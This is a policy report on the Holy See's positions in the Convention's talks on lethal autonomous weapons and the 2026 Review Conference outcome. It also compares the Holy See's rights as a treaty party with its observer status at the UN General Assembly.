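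The ban on targeting people is familiar in these talks, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended one since 2021. The second ban is much stricter than existing law, under which an attack on a military target can be lawful even if the attacker expects it to kill civilians, provided the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The wording that Catholic Culture quotes allows no such weighing. Read literally, it would prohibit a state from using an autonomous weapon against an ammunition depot if it expected even one accidental death, though the state could lawfully bomb the same depot from a crewed aircraft. Few governments that own such weapons would accept that. The two bans would probably leave only a small class of systems to regulate, those that attack objects in places without people, such as the warship's missile defences.

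The paper is dated 19 November, the fourth day of a conference scheduled to last five. Unless the mission had shared its ideas earlier, other delegations had little time to draw on it.

### The objection that existing law is enough

At the preparatory committee in September, Russia made the main case against new rules. Its delegate argued that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that there were no convincing arguments for more restrictions or prohibitions. He also claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can make war less harmful. Russia accepts that human control matters, but wants each state to choose what form it takes.

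Much of the Holy See's November paper can be read as an answer to Russia, although the passages quoted in the press do not name the country. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. According to InfoVaticana, the Holy See argues that these judgments require human virtues that no machine can exercise. On that view, a state that leaves these judgments to a machine is no longer applying the existing law, even if it believes that the law is sufficient.

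The Holy See's reply to the claim about reducing harm is more practical. PCH24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026), an article on a Polish Catholic site, reports its warning that heavy reliance on automated assessments can weaken a person's independent judgment even under formal supervision. This is a good argument against letting each state choose its own form of control, because an operator who approves every suggestion on a screen would satisfy a loose rule. The Holy See also warned that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and "trigger a rapid and uncontrollable escalation", a risk that would remain even if each weapon were accurate when used alone.

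Unlike the moral argument, these practical arguments depend on evidence, and better machines could weaken some of them. If trials showed that autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, Russia would count that as a reason to use the weapons. The Holy See would still object, because in its view "moral judgement cannot be reduced to a calculation". Its central argument is therefore unlikely to persuade states that judge weapons by their results.

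InfoVaticana points out that the Holy See's paper does not discuss whether war can be just. That same week, Cardinal Michael Czerny had said at a presentation of the encyclical in Sofia that the Pope considers just war theory outdated. In the paper, the mission argues from the rules on how to fight and does not dispute the right to armed defence. This was sensible because the treaty body's members all keep that right and had come to discuss weapons.

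### The conference's decision

The conference ran over into Saturday 21 November. The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is done, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The group's first sessions are in March and in August and September 2027.

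| The Holy See's request | What the parties decided |
|---|---|
| Negotiate a legally binding instrument | Draft an instrument, with its legal form left open |
| Observe a moratorium in the meantime | No moratorium |
| Prohibit systems that target people or can be expected to kill by accident | No prohibition yet; the experts may discuss one |
| Create an international organisation for artificial intelligence | No such organisation |

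The Holy See came closest to its goal on the issue in the first row. Under the previous mandate, the experts were to produce only "elements". Under the new one, they are to produce an instrument, so they can now write provisions that a protocol could use. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

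Jurist reports that the group is also supposed to recommend whether the text should be binding. The United States, which prefers voluntary norms, and Russia can each block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028.

### Evidence of influence

There is little sign that the Holy See's papers shaped the expert group's text. The report does require human judgment and control, which the Holy See has wanted since 2014, but the Red Cross, Austria and the campaign groups wanted it too, and even Russia accepts it in some form. In the chair's summary, the purpose of control is to ensure compliance with the law, while for the Holy See control matters even when the machine would have complied. The summary doesn't mention dignity, conscience or anything like the distinction between choices and decisions.

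The clearest borrowing of the mission's words is in Pope Francis's message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, which repeated almost unchanged the mission's 2021 sentence about moral judgment and algorithms. Balestrero then cited the Pope's teaching to the experts, so the mission and the popes have borrowed language from each other.

The Holy See has also stayed out of at least one large joint effort. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on the expert group's work on behalf of 44 states. The Holy See is not among the sponsors, though Palestine is, and so is Thailand, which is not a party to the Convention. Nor was the Holy See one of the seven states that Jurist names as leading the push for a binding protocol in November 2026. It joined a joint proposal on cluster munitions in 2006, so it has no general rule against them, but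 it has not explained its absence from the 2025 paper.

Campaigners have welcomed the Holy See's support. Jonathan Frerichs of the peace movement Pax Christi told Catholic Review in 2021 that the Holy See "has said it as well as anybody" on keeping machines out of life-and-death decisions. Because Pax Christi is Catholic, his praise is better evidence of agreement with the Holy See than of its influence.

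The Holy See is probably among the states in the campaigners' latest count of support for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch listed it in 2020 as one of thirty countries that had called for a ban, and the Holy See's own working paper asks for a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 76 states, 70 of them parties to the Convention, favoured moving to negotiations in September 2026. Midway through the Review Conference, the campaign published a higher figure under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more loosely, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" one, and does not name them.

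## How does this differ from the Holy See's place in UN bodies?

In the UN General Assembly, the Holy See can speak and circulate documents, but it cannot vote, hold office or sponsor a resolution on autonomous weapons. It is not a UN member, so it has only the rights that the member states have chosen to give it. In the Convention's meetings, it has the same rights as every other party because it joined the treaty.

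### Observer status in the General Assembly

The Holy See became a Permanent Observer State on 6 April 1964, and for forty years its rights in the General Assembly rested largely on custom. The Assembly set them out in a ten-point annex to resolution 58/314 of 1 July 2004, which the Holy See's New York mission reproduces on its website. That August the United Nations (2004) published a note by the Secretary-General, A/58/871, explaining how each point works in practice.

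The Holy See has fairly generous speaking rights in the Assembly. It may take part in the general debate, the annual round of speeches by national leaders, and may speak on any agenda item in plenary, in both cases after the last member state on the list for that meeting. It may also reply to other speakers, with replies taken in the order they are requested. It has six seats in the Assembly hall, behind the members and ahead of the other observers.

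The Holy See's procedural rights are much weaker in UN bodies. It may raise a point of order only about proceedings that involve it, and never about the conduct of a vote. It cannot appeal against the presiding officer's ruling or move to close a debate or adjourn a meeting.

The Holy See can have its communications issued as official documents without asking a member state to submit them. Before 2004, it spread its views through press releases, according to UN News' *Resolution expands participation of Holy See in UN*.

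The tightest limits are on proposals. The Holy See may only co-sponsor a draft resolution or amendment, and only if the text refers to the Holy See. Even then, the Assembly acts on the text only if a member state asks it to. There is no reason for a resolution on autonomous weapons to mention the Holy See, so in practice the Holy See cannot co-sponsor one or propose changes to it.

The last point in the annex bars the Holy See from voting or putting forward candidates. The Secretary-General's note interprets this broadly to mean that the Holy See can neither stand for election or appointment nor nominate anyone else.

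Observer States need not face all of these limits. In May 2024 the Assembly gave Palestine, the other observer State, the right to submit proposals and to hold office in the Assembly's main committees, but still no vote. The Holy See has not received the same additional rights.

### Where the Holy See does vote at the UN

The Secretary-General's note contains an exception for UN conferences open to "all States", meaning UN members and members of the specialised agencies. Because the Holy See belongs to at least one such agency, the World Intellectual Property Organization, it can vote, nominate candidates, stand for office and raise points of order at these conferences like any member state, and it sits among the others in alphabetical order. It could also vote for the judges of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

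This exception has mattered for disarmament. In 2017 the Holy See voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a conference convened by the Assembly adopted by 122 votes to 1.

The Holy See is also a full member of some bodies in or close to the UN system, such as the UN Conference on Trade and Development and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It is an observer in others, including the World Health Organization and UNESCO. This section therefore compares its place in the Convention with its place in the Assembly's ordinary sessions, where most UN debate on autonomous weapons outside the Convention takes place.

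| | General Assembly (observer State) | The Convention (party) |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | On any item, after the member states | On any item, as a party |
| Papers | Issued directly as official documents | Issued directly as official documents |
| Proposals | Co-sponsor only, on texts that mention the Holy See | Any proposal, including amendments and new protocols |
| Decisions | No vote | Can block consensus |
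| Office | Cannot stand or nominate | Eligible for every post |
| Costs | Contribution at a rate for non-members | Share of meeting costs on an adjusted UN scale |

The two positions are nearly the same for a delegation that only wants to state its views. They differ most on proposals and decisions.

### One month, two decisions

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all 193 UN members, voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots used the headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Holy See could not have been one of the 163 because it has no vote in the committee. It could speak there and circulate a document, but it could not sponsor or amend the draft.

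A month later, at the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, the Convention's parties agreed to begin drafting an instrument. *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports the conference president as saying that the 128 participating states had agreed to this. The Convention has 128 parties, so his figure includes the Holy See and probably some parties that did not attend.

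The Holy See's agreement was legally necessary in Geneva, as it could not be in New York, but the Holy See agreed to a weaker result than it wanted. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the number of countries in favour at around 100, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed to binding measures. In the Assembly, those three countries would have lost the vote heavily.

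The Assembly had been voting on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The First Committee approved its first resolution on them that November (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of "Member States and observer States", so the Holy See could at least contribute in writing. In November 2025 the committee approved another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (United Nations, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

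These resolutions do not bind states. The 2025 text called on the Convention's parties to complete the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations", but the parties were free to ignore it. The Convention can produce a protocol that binds the states that accept it, but any party can block its adoption. The Holy See has a full say in those negotiations, though a few states can refuse what it wants. It has no vote in the General Assembly, where a large majority already agrees with much of its position.

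More than sixty UN members are outside the Convention, and voting for a non-binding resolution commits a government to much less than backing a treaty does. The gap between 163 supporters in New York and about 100 in Geneva therefore does not mean that sixty governments changed their minds in a month.

The General Assembly could also convene a treaty conference by majority vote, as it did for nuclear weapons. If it opened the conference to all states, the Holy See would have a vote. But the nuclear powers boycotted the 2017 negotiations and have not joined the treaty, and the main military powers could likewise boycott a conference on autonomous weapons and stay out of any treaty it produced.

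### What the Holy See has said in New York

The Holy See had already used its place in the general debate to raise the subject. In September 2023 its foreign minister, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, asked world leaders to pause autonomous weapons long enough to negotiate an agreement, as The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023) reported.

From 2024, the Holy See's New York mission linked its requests to a deadline proposed by the UN Secretary-General, who had called in July 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight. The Holy See welcomed this recommendation in the First Committee in autumn 2024. In a separate speech on conventional weapons that autumn, it asked states not to develop these weapons in the meantime, because such weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects".

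On 22 May 2025, the mission repeated its support for the 2026 deadline in a debate on protecting civilians. The Holy See (2025) argued there that meaningful human control is a moral responsibility as well as a matter of legal accountability.

Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, then head of the New York mission, used stronger language that October. In his *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia* (2025) to the First Committee, he said that the weapons cross every legal, security, humanitarian and, "above all, ethical" boundary. He urged "all Member States" to support the Secretary-General's call. A week later the Holy See (2025) asked states to refrain from "developing or employing" the weapons until there was a treaty, whereas its request a year earlier had covered only development.

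These speeches are shorter and less technical than the mission's papers in Geneva. They propose no treaty wording, which is reasonable for a delegation that cannot put wording to a vote, and their main use is probably to encourage governments that can.

By October 2026 Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis had taken over the mission. ICN's *Vatican at UN Statement on Outer Space* (2026) reports that on 21 October he told the First Committee that existing law does not prohibit every kind of weapon in outer space, and that he supported binding measures to prevent an arms race there. Catholic Culture's *Holy See ‘deeply concerned’ by withdrawals from international weapons treaties* reports that he also criticised recent withdrawals from the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Neither account mentions autonomous weapons, although the same committee voted on them that month. The Secretary-General's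 deadline was then two months away, and the Review Conference's decision in November meant that any treaty made under the Convention would come after it.

### The Conference on Disarmament and the Human Rights Council

The Conference on Disarmament also meets in Geneva, often with the same diplomats, but it is separate from the Convention. It has 65 members, who decide by consensus. They negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, and have not agreed on a treaty since. The Holy See is not a member, so it can address the conference as an observer but cannot block a decision.

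Monsignor Daniel Pacho, responsible for multilateral affairs at the Secretariat of State, spoke for the Holy See there in February 2026. He said that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, human moral judgment disappears, "as does the burden of responsibility", which lowers the threshold for conflict. He asked for an immediate moratorium on developing and using these weapons. Crux noted that the US defense secretary had called for more AI and autonomy in military planning in a memo circulated the month before.

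Pacho also complained that the conference had been "held hostage to a stalemate" for years and had lost its purpose, which is to negotiate disarmament treaties. He blamed states that prefer force to dialogue and praised diplomacy that seeks consensus. But the consensus rule is also part of the explanation, because it allows those states to paralyse the conference. The Convention can be paralysed in the same way, though there the Holy See benefits from the rule.

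The General Assembly elects the Human Rights Council's 47 members from among UN member states, so the Holy See cannot join. It attends as an observer and may speak, but the Council can adopt a resolution by majority even if the Holy See objects.

### Why a party's delegate is called "Permanent Observer"

Archbishop Ettore Balestrero's title can make it seem that the Holy See only observed the talks on autonomous weapons. WFIN's *Holy See urges ‘moratorium’ on development of autonomous killing weapons*, for example, calls him "Permanent Observer to the United Nations in Geneva" when reporting his speech to the Convention's expert group.

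The Holy See's representative uses his UN title at the Convention's meetings because the Convention has no permanent diplomatic missions. Governments choose which diplomats to send, usually people who already work in Geneva, and those diplomats keep their existing titles. For example, Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group, was the Dutch permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament, which is a separate body. A delegate's title does not affect their rights at a meeting.

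### The campaign against its UN status

In 1999 Catholics for a Free Choice (now Catholics for Choice), an American abortion-rights group then led by Frances Kissling, began a campaign to end the Holy See's status as an observer State. The campaign, "See Change", argued that the Holy See is not a nation-state and that its position is unfair to other religions, which have no similar status. Much of the anger behind the campaign came from the UN conferences on population in 1994 and on women in 1995, where the Holy See took part as a state and opposed language on contraception and abortion.

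No UN member state supported the campaign, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican's Status Has Added Clout at UN*. The newspaper is openly hostile to Kissling's group, but later events fit its account. The General Assembly adopted resolution 58/314 without a vote (United Nations, 2004). In the Holy See's *Declaration after the adoption of the draft resolution A/58/L.64* (2004), Archbishop Celestino Migliore, then head of its New York mission, recalled that the Assembly's president had submitted the text himself and that Italy's ambassador had led the consultations.

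The resolution was adopted without a vote, which shows that no member cared enough to force one. That was still a bad result for the campaign to abolish the Holy See's status. One opponent of the campaign overstated the result in telling the Register that the nations of the world had "unanimously" endorsed the Holy See's voice. A Vatican official told the newspaper, more modestly, that the resolution mostly made existing practice "concrete".

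Migliore also said that the Holy See chose not to have a vote, and the Register wrote that it has none "at its request", so as to remain a moral force and not a political one. This is true in that the Holy See has never applied for membership. But it could not choose to vote as an observer, because the UN Charter gives votes only to members, and membership would require the approval of the Security Council and two-thirds of the General Assembly.

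The Holy See does take part in decisions elsewhere. It voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, and it can block decisions in the Convention. Its reluctance seems to be about the Assembly in particular, where members vote on wars, sanctions and one another's conduct. A party to the Convention rarely has to take sides in that way, because the parties decide by consensus rather than by vote.

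The criticism has little effect on the Holy See's standing as a treaty party. If the Assembly withdrew its observer status, the Holy See would lose its seat in New York but remain a party to the Convention, which has no procedure for expelling parties. The claim that it is not a state is a more serious challenge, because only states can accede. But the other parties accepted its accession without objection, and the campaign was about the UN, not weapons treaties.

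In resolution 58/314 the Assembly cited the Holy See's membership of "the main disarmament treaties" among its reasons for giving the Holy See a larger role. A successful campaign might have done more harm to future accessions. The Secretary-General follows the Assembly's practice on who counts as a state, so if the Assembly had decided that the Holy See was merely a religious organisation, the Holy See could have found it harder to join new treaties. That decision would probably not have kept it out of a new protocol on autonomous weapons, which it could accept as an existing party to the Convention.
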